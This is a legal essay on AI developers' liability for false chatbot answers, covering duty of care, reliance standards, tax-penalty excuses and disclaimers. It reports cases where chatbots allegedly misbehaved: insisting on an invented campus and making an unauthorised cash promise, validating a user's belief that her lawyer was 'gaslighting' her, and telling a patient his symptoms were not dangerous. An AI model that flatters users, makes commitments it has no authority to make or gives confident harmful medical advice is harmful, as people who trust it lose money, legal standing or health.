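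The Ninth Circuit said in *Winter* that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It suggested in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The distinction between the chart and the guide is not entirely convincing, because a forager uses a picture of a death cap in much the same way as a pilot uses a chart, and a mistake can be just as fatal.

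### Which line fits a general assistant

A general assistant resembles the mushroom guide in its range and its audience. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest assistants, on every subject, and a developer cannot know what any of them will do with an answer. If a developer owed all of them a duty of care for every sentence, its total potential liability would be at least as hard to calculate as the accountants' was.

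The publisher in *Winter* did not write the book and gave every reader the same pages, whereas an assistant composes a new answer for one person, who has often just explained what the answer is for. Cardozo feared liability to an unlimited number of people for a single statement, but each of an assistant's answers usually has only one reader. A large bank also has millions of customers, and few people would say this excuses it from taking care when one of them asks about a mortgage. The developer's better argument is that a model repeats its mistakes. A bank clerk who misunderstands a rule misleads the customers at one counter, while a model that has learned the rule wrongly can give the same bad answer to thousands of users in a week.

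The charts are not a close analogy for an assistant's answers either. Jeppesen sold identical sheets to every pilot and could have checked each one before printing it, whereas a developer cannot check answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The court in *Saloomey* also stressed mass production, and suggested that information tailored to an individual customer might not be a product. Tailoring an assistant's answer to one user therefore makes it less like a chart and more like the weighers' certificate.

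Whether a developer owed a user care probably depends more on what the user asked than on what kind of company the developer is. A user who asks which poisonous mushrooms grow in Oregon is using the system like an encyclopedia. A user who uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks "can I eat this one for dinner?" has revealed who will rely on the answer, for what purpose and at what risk, which is all that the weighers knew in *Glanzer* and more. Whether the developer "knows" any of this is unsettled when its software has processed the message but no employee has read it. But it would be odd if a company could avoid having the knowledge that creates a duty simply by automating the conversation.

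A federal court in Florida had to fit a chatbot into these categories in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used the company's chatbot characters. On a motion to dismiss, the judge allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, as opposed to ideas or expression within it, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That distinction is hard to apply to false answers. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a drug, the error could be described as a defect in the app or as a bad idea it expressed. An appeal court is unlikely to settle the point in that case, because the company and Google reportedly reached a settlement with five families in January 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *AI in Health Care*, 2026).

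In the introduction to her essay on negligent AI speech, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, law professor Jane Bambauer doubts that any existing category will work without changes. She writes that bad advice on the internet came from countless ordinary people, whereas much bad advice from AI will come from a few rich companies that make attractive defendants. If those companies owe the listener no duty of care, a claim against them fails early, even if the listener could prove everything else. Bambauer concludes that the present rules could prove too broad, too narrow, or both, depending on which comparisons judges choose.

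If judges follow *Winter*, a developer that knows its model misstates a common drug dose has little legal reason to fix the error. If they follow the chart cases, the developer pays for mistakes that no sensible testing would have caught, and may refuse all medical questions, including the many its model would have answered correctly.

The best opposing view is that negligence law is flexible enough to avoid both results. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better than strict liability does, partly because it considers the benefits of a risky activity to other people. The article proposes that judges widen the duty of care step by step. Developers would owe a duty for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A claimant could also reach a jury without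 further proof of carelessness if the model clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect.

Ramakrishnan probably has the stronger argument on physical injury, where judges are used to adjusting the standard of care as a technology changes. The proposal covers fewer financial losses than it first appears to. It might cover an assistant that defrauds its user, but one that makes an honest-looking mistake about a refund or a lease is not doing anything like a crime. A listener who lost money through such a mistake would still need to rely on the reasoning in *Glanzer*.

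### The invented campus in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China assumed, without deciding, that an AI company owes its users some care, and then asked how much. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. It described a campus that did not exist and insisted that it did when he objected. When Liang produced evidence, the chatbot said he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

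The court dismissed the whole claim. The promise did not bind the company, which had never authorised the chatbot to make promises. For the false information, the judges applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code. They classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, in part because its output has no standardised quality that anyone could inspect. They also thought strict liability would hold back innovation. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that the court considered content generation generally not a high-risk activity and thought developers had limited control over the output.

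The court set out three duties of reasonable care, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons explains in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The company had to screen strictly for illegal and harmful content, but it did not have to guarantee that everything else was accurate. It had to tell users prominently that answers came from AI and might be wrong, with specific warnings where someone's safety or property was at stake. It also had to use industry-standard technical measures so that its reliability reached the market average. The defendant had displayed notices on its welcome page and beside the conversation, completed the required government filings, and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. The court said it would expect more from services in healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship.

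Under a market-average standard, no company is at fault if every company's model invents campuses at about the same rate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard this way, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

According to Sixth Tone, the court found that the false answer had not affected any of Liang's later decisions, which is a simpler reason for his claim to fail and would have defeated it in London or New York as well. He hadn't applied to the campus or travelled to it, and by the end of the conversation he was himself proving that it did not exist. So the judgment is weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat a student who missed an admissions deadline because of a chatbot.

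Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as "pragmatic on accuracy". She dates the dismissal to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was in effect.

### An insurer that never asked ChatGPT anything

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the insurer Nippon Life claims a loss from what ChatGPT told someone else, Graciela Dela Torre. She settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer reminded her that she had signed a release. Nippon alleges that she uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", that ChatGPT agreed, and that she dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. When the motion failed, she allegedly used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit. ABA Journal's *OpenAI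 sued for practicing law without a license* counts 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements among the papers that Nippon blames on ChatGPT.

Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. The insurer could hardly have pleaded negligent misrepresentation, because none of ChatGPT's answers were meant to guide it. It also never believed any of them, whereas even the lender in *Ultramares* had read and trusted the certificate.

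Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists Nippon's three claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. None of them requires reliance by Nippon, but interference normally requires that the defendant meant to cause the breach. OpenAI argues that a system which predicts words cannot intend anything. Nippon replies that the relevant intention is OpenAI's, and that OpenAI showed that intention in how it trained the model.

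The licensing claim has a different weakness. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, traces the Illinois rules to a statute that the state's supreme court applied in 1841. The court saw the restriction as protecting a litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". On that reading the statute protects Dela Torre, so it would be odd for Nippon, her opponent, to enforce it. Illinois also has a 1917 statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon did not rely on it.

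In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The same filing called ChatGPT a "helpful tool and research aid" that advances access to justice. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of both descriptions. The tension between them would matter more if Dela Torre were the one suing. Under *Hedley Byrne*, offering people legal help can lead a court to find that a company has assumed responsibility for that help, and a company that disclaims all legal skill is trying to avoid that finding. On 9 October 2026, the case was still pending and the court had not ruled on OpenAI's request.

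### The pastor and his recovery plan

Scott Winters's case against OpenAI is much closer to a dispute between adviser and listener. Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued in the San Francisco Superior Court in July 2026. No court has tested the allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers drafted. The complaint alleges that he uploaded laboratory results and X-rays, and that ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system and wrote him a personal recovery plan. It allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only if he had eight to ten more. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it answered that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought lack of movement was the likely cause.

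If these allegations are true, they satisfy most of Lord Oliver's list. The system had the patient's records, he had told it what he wanted the advice for, and it had offered to design a treatment for him. His loss is also physical, so the American limits on liability for lost money do not apply. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. That position bears on what the company undertook to do, but the complaint alleges that reminders to see a doctor became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

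Winters's lawyers mostly attacked the product. According to ArentFox Schiff, his eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unlicensed practice of medicine. The medical claim could weaken the product claims. To show that ChatGPT practised medicine, Winters will stress how closely the advice fitted him, but the court in *Saloomey* thought that tailored information might not be a product. The failure-to-warn claim avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns how OpenAI presented the whole system rather than one answer.

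In the latest known ruling, which was procedural, the court joined the case to the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", which began with twelve suits in February 2026, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Even if Winters establishes a duty, he will have to explain why he followed the chatbot when, by his own account, relatives were urging him to see a doctor.

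## Deciding whether the listener was entitled to rely

Winters's relatives could seriously harm his case, because a listener can lose even if the speaker owed him care. The judge or jury will also ask whether he had good enough grounds for believing what he read. American courts use three standards for how good those grounds must be, depending on the kind of claim.

### Actual, justifiable and reasonable reliance

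The US Supreme Court compared all three in *Field v. Mans* (1995). William and Norinne Field had sold land for $462,500 to Philip Mans's company, and Mans personally guaranteed $187,500 of the price. Under the mortgage deed, the unpaid balance became payable if the company transferred the land without the Fields' consent. The company did so in October 1987. The next day Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive the clause, without mentioning the transfer. They asked for $10,500, Mans offered $500, and the correspondence stopped. Property prices then collapsed, and Mans filed for bankruptcy in December 1990. The Fields learned of the transfer two months later, after their lawyer found it in the public register of deeds.

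Bankruptcy wipes out most debts but can leave those incurred by fraud, so the Fields had to show that they had relied on the letters. The bankruptcy judge found that they had, but thought a prudent person would have asked a lawyer whether Mans could transfer the land and then checked whether he already had. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the judge had required too much of them, and sent the case back.

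Actual reliance, the weakest requirement, means that the listener believed the statement and acted on it. Liang could not have met even this requirement in Hangzhou, because the invented campus did not change what he did. Justifiable reliance means that the belief was also defensible for this particular listener, given what they knew and what was plain to see. The Court took its illustrations from the Restatement. If a seller says that land has no mortgage on it, the buyer may believe this even if the register that would disprove it is across the street. But someone who inspects a horse and buys it as "sound" cannot complain later that it has one eye. A buyer who knows nothing about horses may be excused for missing a subtler defect that any horseman would notice. Reasonable reliance is stricter because it depends on what a careful person would have done, and a careful person would have checked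 the register.

The Fields' failure to search the register therefore defeated their claim under the stricter standard, but would not have done so under the justifiable standard. It hurt their case more that Mr Field's boss told him in 1988 that somebody else was claiming to own the property. Even under the justifiable standard, a listener who comes across a warning sign has to look into it, so the Fields' trust in the letters was easier to defend in 1987 than a year later.

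The same differences apply if a dishonest car dealer sets up its chatbot to say that a damaged car has never been in an accident. A first-time buyer who believes the chatbot is justified in relying on it, although a careful person might have paid for a history report. A mechanic who has seen the car's welded frame is not justified in relying on it. A buyer who chose the car for its colour and never read the chatbot's answer did not rely on it at all.

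Most American states use the middle standard for fraud, justifiable reliance. The Court counted 46 states that had adopted a standard by 1978. Of these, 36 required something like justifiable reliance, five required reasonable reliance, and five required only actual reliance. The Court reasoned that the law should protect a careless victim because a liar deserves less consideration than the person deceived. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because the more foolish a belief is, the harder it is to accept that the victim held it.

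That reason mostly doesn't apply when the system's false answer is an honest mistake. A user who sues over a false AI answer will usually allege carelessness, and under the Restatement a negligent listener cannot recover from a merely careless speaker. The rule still uses the word "justifiable", but in effect the listener's reliance has to be reasonable. So *Field* would help a gullible user most against a company that knew its system's statements were false, and much less in an ordinary case about a hallucination.

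### What courts weigh

Judges usually start with the listener's knowledge and experience. Among the state decisions that the Court collected in *Field*, South Carolina's considered the parties' intelligence, age, experience, and mental and physical condition. Washington's test was whether the claimant had a right to rely given his own condition, regardless of what a prudent man would have done. On that approach, it would matter that Winters was ill and frightened when he asked about his symptoms. A user's knowledge of AI systems would also matter, because someone who had caught an assistant inventing a court case earlier that day would have a poor excuse for trusting the next one it cited.

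The speaker's apparent expertise also matters, but it is harder to judge with an AI system. A customer can see that a furniture shop has no expertise in blood-pressure tablets. A general assistant answers questions about tablets, tenancies and sofas with equal fluency, so its fluency is no evidence of its reliability on any of them. The company's statements about the system are better evidence. A tax company that advertises an assistant for tax questions gives its customers more reason to believe the answers than a developer that offers a general writing tool does.

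Courts also distinguish facts from opinions. Under section 542 of the Restatement, a listener generally may not rely on the other party's mere opinion, such as that a house is a good investment. The main exceptions are for speakers who claim special knowledge that the listener lacks and for those in a position of trust. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund rule, which was plainly a matter of fact. The tenant's question about withholding rent is harder to classify, because answering it means applying law to a situation, and lawyers disagree about such things. If the assistant had presented its answer as a settled rule, a court could reasonably treat it as a statement of fact about the law.

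High stakes and warning signs both call for more care. What counts as a warning sign in an AI answer is still fairly unsettled, but some defects are obvious to anyone, such as a deadline of 31 June, a link to a page that does not exist, or two answers in one conversation that contradict each other. The most harmful errors tend to look like the rest of the answer. Only someone with experience in the subject would notice a wrong dosage threshold or an invented exception to a fare rule.

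A defendant's most natural argument is that the listener could easily have checked, and judges have treated it very differently. The Munich court refused to excuse Google on the ground that readers could have opened the links, although that case concerned the publisher's reputation, not a reader's loss. In *Steel v NRAM* the lender lost because it had not opened its own file. The ease of a check matters little if nothing prompted the listener to make it. In *Steel* the other side's solicitor had asked the lender to give up valuable security, which should have prompted it to check.

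No court assigns fixed weights to these factors, so it is hard to predict how a judge would combine them in a case about a chatbot. American tax law gives clearer guidance because its judges have had to specify when relying on an adviser excuses a mistake.

### Advice that excuses a tax penalty

An American taxpayer who underpays through negligence owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The taxpayer can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith, typically by having relied on a professional. In *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r* (2000), the US Tax Court required the taxpayer to prove that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, that the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

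The taxpayers, who were doctors and their practices, met none of the three requirements. They had paid for a life insurance product at prices far above the cost of ordinary cover, with the excess building up value for the doctors, and had claimed tax deductions for the payments. Their adviser, Mr Cohen, was an insurance agent who was not a tax specialist, had never said he was, and stood to profit from the sale. The court thought that anyone investing so much money, and especially an educated person, would have asked a tax professional, because the promised benefits were "simply too good to be true". The doctors also pointed to opinion letters by lawyers and accountants, but produced no credible evidence that any doctor had read one. One doctor had shown his accountant something about the scheme, and the accountant expressed reservations, which the doctor did not consider "major".

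Having accountants prepare their tax returns did not help the doctors. An accountant who fills in a return has not necessarily given an opinion on every figure in it. Cole (2023) similarly explains for tax practitioners that the client must have relied on actual advice involving professional judgment, which a clerical error does not involve. Clients also have to read what they sign. The Tax Adviser notes that the Tax Court held in *Pratt* (2002) that relying on a preparer is unreasonable when a quick look at the return would reveal the mistake. In a case that Wood LLP describes, an accountant left $3.4 million of income off a return. The client, Mr Woodsum, had received an official form showing that income, and the court upheld a $104,000 penalty.

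The US Supreme Court had already limited reliance on advisers in *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Boyle, the executor of his mother's will, hired a lawyer to handle the estate. He supplied all the records, asked several times about the tax return, and heard each time that it would be on time. But the lawyer's office had left the deadline off its calendar and filed the return three months late. All nine justices held that Boyle had to pay the penalty, because it takes no special training to find out a deadline and make sure it is met.

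But the Court treated advice about what the law is differently. In a passage that Wood LLP quotes, it said that most taxpayers cannot spot an error in an accountant's or lawyer's substantive advice, and that making them get a second opinion would "nullify the very purpose of seeking the advice of a presumed expert". This leaves open the situation of a client who files by a date that the lawyer got wrong. In *Thouron*, which The Tax Adviser (2015) discusses, a later appeal court read *Boyle* as treating this situation separately from both a forgotten filing and wrong advice on tax law.

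*Boyle* is useful for AI because its outcome depends on whether the listener could check the advice. A user who relies on an assistant's wrong filing date would probably get little sympathy, because they could have found the right one on the tax authority's website in a minute. If the assistant wrongly says that a payment is not taxable, the user may be unable to notice the error, just as most clients could not notice it in a lawyer's letter. Whether the user is excused then depends on whether an assistant is the sort of adviser people may trust.

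British tax tribunals have a comparable rule, with a standard somewhere between justifiable and reasonable. Under a 1991 decision quoted in Tax Journal, the judge asks whether the conduct was reasonable for a responsible trader with the taxpayer's experience and attributes in the same situation. There too, an adviser's mistake does not by itself excuse the taxpayer. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* reports a case in which two taxpayers blamed their adviser when they failed to comply with notices from HMRC, the UK tax authority. They had not queried HMRC's repeated warnings, and the Upper Tribunal upheld the finding that they had no reasonable excuse. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Gerrit Wals v The Commissioners For HMRC* (2025), a man who had relied on a chartered accountant but knew about late-filing penalties escaped only one penalty.

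### TurboTax as an adviser

American taxpayers blamed software for their errors long before chatbots existed. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), a man argued that he should not pay a penalty because he had prepared his returns with TurboTax, a program that asks questions and fills in the forms. The Tax Court said that tax software is only as good as the information its user enters, and upheld a penalty on errors he had conceded. He had not shown that anything in the program led him to make them.

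In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), by contrast, the taxpayer won. Olsen had bought an upgraded version of his tax software to deal with an unfamiliar form, but he made a mistake entering the figures that left some income off his return. The Tax Court accepted that he had tried to get it right and cancelled the penalty. This is the best-known win for a software user, but the court was excusing a careful man's isolated mistake, and the software had not given wrong advice. The court also decided the case under a simplified procedure for small cases, so other judges need not follow it.

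In *Spottiswood v. United States* (2018), a couple sent their tax return through TurboTax, but the IRS rejected the electronic filing. They did not discover this until long after the deadline. A federal court in California applied *Boyle* and upheld the late-filing penalty.

The case closest to a chatbot dispute is *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Jiaxing Huang's parents, who lived abroad, gave her money in 2015 and 2016 to move to the United States and buy a house. She did her taxes with TurboTax. TurboTax's guidance to users was that the giver, not the recipient, had to report a gift of money, "no matter how much or how little". That is right for an ordinary gift within the United States, but the recipient of a large gift from a foreign person has to report it on a separate form, even if no tax is due. Huang found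 this out in April 2018 and promptly filed the forms. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) responded with automatic penalties of $62,496.25 and $28,742.50.

After an appeal within the IRS, $36,495.50 of the penalty remained. Huang paid it and sued for a refund without a lawyer. She argued that she was no tax expert, that the rule was obscure, and that TurboTax counted as a competent professional. The government replied that she had not consulted a professional and had not alleged that she entered complete and accurate data about each gift. It also cited *Spottiswood*.

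On 28 May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss this part of Huang's claim but dismissed the other three. He pointed out that the court in *Spottiswood* had ruled after looking at the evidence, whereas Huang only had to describe a plausible case. In his view, her inexperience, the complexity of the law and her speed in correcting the mistake could together amount to reasonable cause. He also considered it premature, given *Olsen*, to reject a defence based on software.

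A better reason to distinguish *Spottiswood* follows from *Boyle*. The couple in *Spottiswood* missed a filing that they could have confirmed themselves. Huang received a wrong answer about whether the law required her to report anything, and she had no obvious way to know it was wrong. Both results can be right without any general rule about software.

Law firms have read rather too much into the ruling. Farrell Fritz reports that the court found relying on tax software analogous to relying on a competent professional, but the order presents that comparison as Huang's argument. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS’s Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* is more careful, saying it is still undecided whether TurboTax's information can count as advice. The May 2025 order is the latest known ruling in the case.

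A year later, another judge of the same court considered a very similar dispute in *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). Jinming Zhang had also used TurboTax and failed to report money from her family in China, in her case $287,108 in wedding gifts. The IRS charged her the maximum penalty of 25%, or $71,777, and later reduced it by a fifth. This time it conceded that her claim of reasonable cause should go ahead. Zhang might still find it harder to win than Huang. She had studied for a master's degree in accounting, worked as an internal auditor and come back to the United States to take the accountants' licensing exam, and the order does not report that TurboTax gave her any wrong advice.

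### Penalties and chatbots

No known penalty decision concerns advice from a chatbot. The tax lawyer Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, thinks a defence based on such advice would fail, and attributes this view to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. The Service's page that he relies on, *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, advises people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns, but it does not mention penalties. It also cites a test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers to up to half of 16 complex questions. The test dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

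A taxpayer who relied on a chatbot would have the most trouble with the first part of the *Neonatology* test. Federal regulations define advice as a communication that sets out the analysis or conclusion of "a person" other than the taxpayer. A human presumably wrote or at least edited TurboTax's sentence about gifts, so it can plausibly count as a person's conclusion. But when a language model composes a sentence for one user, perhaps nobody at the company ever sees it. A court could attribute the sentence to the company, which is a person in law, but it would still have to decide whether the company was a competent tax professional. A taxpayer who used a tax company's own assistant would have a fair chance on that point, and a much better one than a taxpayer who used a general-purpose assistant.

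A good argument on the other side is that reasonable cause does not always require professional advice. Huang's judge quoted a regulation under which the most important factor is usually the taxpayer's effort to report the right amount. Someone who described the gift accurately, asked a capable assistant whether to report it, and read the official page it linked to has made more effort than many people who never ask. It would be strange to treat that person worse than someone who forgot the form.

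### Directors who rely on experts

Company directors face a similar test when shareholders accuse them of making a careless decision. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its officers and employees, or expert advice from "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care.

An AI model is not a person, so the statute does not easily cover a board that relies on a model's answer. The board could argue that the expert was the company that supplied the model, since boards routinely rely on firms such as investment banks. That comparison is strained because a bank advising on a merger knows which merger it is and signs its opinion, while the developer of a general model may never learn that the board asked anything.

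It is more practical for directors to rely on an officer who has used the model. If the finance director uses a model to value a factory, checks the result and presents it as a report, the other directors are relying on the finance director, and section 141(e) covers that. It does not protect them if the officer merely reads out the model's answer. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on, because the chief executive did not know the essential terms of the deal he was describing. An officer who cannot explain where a model's valuation came from is in much the same position.

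Even if a court read "person" broadly enough to include a software supplier, the board would have to show that it had chosen the system with reasonable care. A brochure or a high score on a general test would be weak evidence of that. Trials on the company's own past valuations would be better evidence. However, a human expert's abilities do not usually change between the interview and the job, while a developer can replace a model several times a year, after which the earlier trials prove less.

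### Giving the adviser the facts

All these rules assume that the listener supplied the facts. A taxpayer who hides a bank account from an accountant cannot blame the accountant's advice, and *Bunney* applies the same idea to software. But people who consult an AI system often do not know which facts matter. A doctor or an accountant deals with this by asking questions. Huang says she entered everything TurboTax prompted her for, but if no prompt covered where her parents lived, she could hardly have known that their address determined the outcome.

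Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much can go wrong when ordinary people use a capable model. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

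On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations showed several reasons for this. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out some relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of the conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer, perhaps because the models had also suggested wrong conditions. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of the same brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care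 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer model may ask better questions and so recover some of the facts that users leave out. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. They used written cases rather than patients, so their result does not show whether the gap between models and their users has closed, but it does suggest that old models do not fully explain the Oxford result.

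Either side in court can use the Oxford numbers. A developer can argue that the user left out the fact that mattered. The user can reply that the company offered health answers to people who predictably leave such facts out, and that a competent adviser would have asked. This reply seems stronger when the missing fact was technical, and weaker when anyone would have mentioned it, such as a known allergy. The numbers also show why a model's high score on a medical exam is poor evidence that a particular patient was right to believe the model: the exam supplies all the facts in advance.

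### When a check is worth its cost

A careful user can decide whether to pay for a second opinion by comparing its price with the expected loss from going without one. Suppose an assistant's answers on some subject are wrong 3% of the time, a professional will check an answer for $200, and a wrong answer would cost the user the whole sum at stake. For a decision worth $30,000, the expected loss without a check is 0.03 × $30,000, or $900, so the check is well worth buying. For a decision worth $500, the expected loss is only $15, so the check is not worth $200. The break-even point is $200 ÷ 0.03, or about $6,667.

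Real checks sometimes miss errors. If the professional catches four out of five, the check on the $30,000 decision saves $720 on average, still far more than it costs, and the break-even point rises to about $8,333. A bigger problem is that the 3% error rate is an average. It can combine common questions that the model almost never gets wrong with obscure ones that it gets wrong one time in five, for which the break-even point for a perfect check falls to $1,000. Users rarely know which kind of question they have asked. The arithmetic also works poorly for decisions such as whether to go to hospital with chest pain, where a mistake may be fatal and checking may take only a free telephone call.

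Judges and juries mostly ask what a sensible person would have done, rather than apply this as a formula. Courts came closest to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Hand was judging a victim's care. A barge had broken loose and sunk while its owner's attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should bear part of its own loss. Lawyers have quoted the formula ever since, but judges and juries seldom have the numbers to put into it.

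Weighing the expected loss against the effort of checking can give a different result from the legal test. Moffatt stood to lose about C$650 if the chatbot's answer was wrong. At an error rate of 3%, that is an expected loss of nearly C$20, and reading the linked page would have taken a couple of minutes, so by this calculation Moffatt should have read it. Rivers held that it was reasonable not to, probably because Moffatt had no reason to think the error rate was anywhere near 3%. People expect an airline to know its own fares. A user who has read that an assistant makes mistakes has reason to expect a higher error rate.

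## Deciding what a warning or disclaimer changes

A disclaimer is a notice that a statement may be wrong or that the speaker accepts no responsibility for it. Most users of AI assistants have read one, because developers usually put a line near the text box warning that the assistant can make mistakes. The developers' terms of use go much further. A disclaimer can affect a listener's claim in three separate ways, which people often confuse when they argue about AI.

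Suppose a pension company's chatbot wrongly tells a customer living in Spain that she can withdraw her savings tax-free. If a notice on the site reads "we accept no responsibility for these answers", the company will argue that it never owed her a duty of care. If the notice reads "this assistant often gets the rules for overseas customers wrong, so ring us before you withdraw anything", the company can argue that a careful person would not have relied on the answer. If she agreed to terms that cap the company's liability at £100, she could win on every other point and still receive only £100.

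A refusal of responsibility gives the user no information about whether the answer is right. A warning about accuracy helps the company only if the user saw it or should have seen it. A cap on damages binds only the people who agreed to it, so the cap in ChatGPT's terms would probably not bind Nippon Life in its suit over answers ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre.

The bank in *Hedley Byrne* avoided liability because its disclaimer prevented a duty of care from arising. Lord Reid thought that a person asked for information can decline, answer with a clear qualification, or answer without one and accept some responsibility. Unlike a human adviser, who makes that choice each time, an AI developer makes it once for billions of answers to questions it has not seen. Its qualification therefore provides very little information about any one answer.

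### A surveyor's disclaimer in red letters

In England, a business can no longer rely on such a notice just because it is clearly worded. The leading case is *Smith v Eric S Bush*, decided by the House of Lords in 1989 and reported in 1990. Jean Smith applied to a building society for a loan to buy a house. She paid £36.89 towards an inspection and signed a form saying that the surveyor's report would come "without any acceptance of responsibility". The report repeated the disclaimer in red. It valued the house at £16,500 and said that no essential repairs were required, so she bought it for £18,000. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof into the main bedroom. The surveyor had noticed that the chimney breasts on the floor below were missing, but had not checked what was holding the chimneys up.

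In *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, reported in Estates Gazette, the judges accepted that the surveyors' notice would have protected them at common law, but it failed under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under that Act, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses only if it proves that relying on the notice is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances.

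In a companion case about a council's surveyor, the Court of Appeal had reasoned that the Act does not apply to a disclaimer that stops a duty from arising, because nobody can be negligent without a duty. The Lords rejected this because any business could then have avoided the Act by wording its disclaimers carefully. Lord Griffiths held that a judge should ask whether the duty would exist "but for" the notice, and then whether the notice is reasonable.

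He listed four things that a judge should always consider: whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether it was practical for the listener to get the advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and what the decision would mean in practice, including who could insure against the loss. Mrs Smith could not negotiate. About 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation, and many could not afford a second one. Checking a chimney was simple work for a surveyor. The surveyors could be expected to have insurance, whereas a buyer could be left with a worthless house.

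An airline whose chatbot misstates the airline's own fares would do badly on all four factors. The developer of a general assistant has a better case on difficulty, since answering questions on every subject is hard, and perhaps on insurance too. Whether the user had alternatives would depend on the question. The tenant who asked about withholding rent might have had no other source of advice but a solicitor she could not afford, while a user who wanted a filing date could have found it free on an official website.

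The Lords also heard that the building society had begun offering buyers a choice between a valuation without liability and a report for which the surveyor accepted a duty of care. Few buyers chose the report, which cost £100 to £200 more, although the surveyors' own lawyer agreed that it involved no extra work. An AI company could also offer to accept a duty of care for an extra charge, and the size of that charge would be a useful clue to how often the company expects its system to be wrong.

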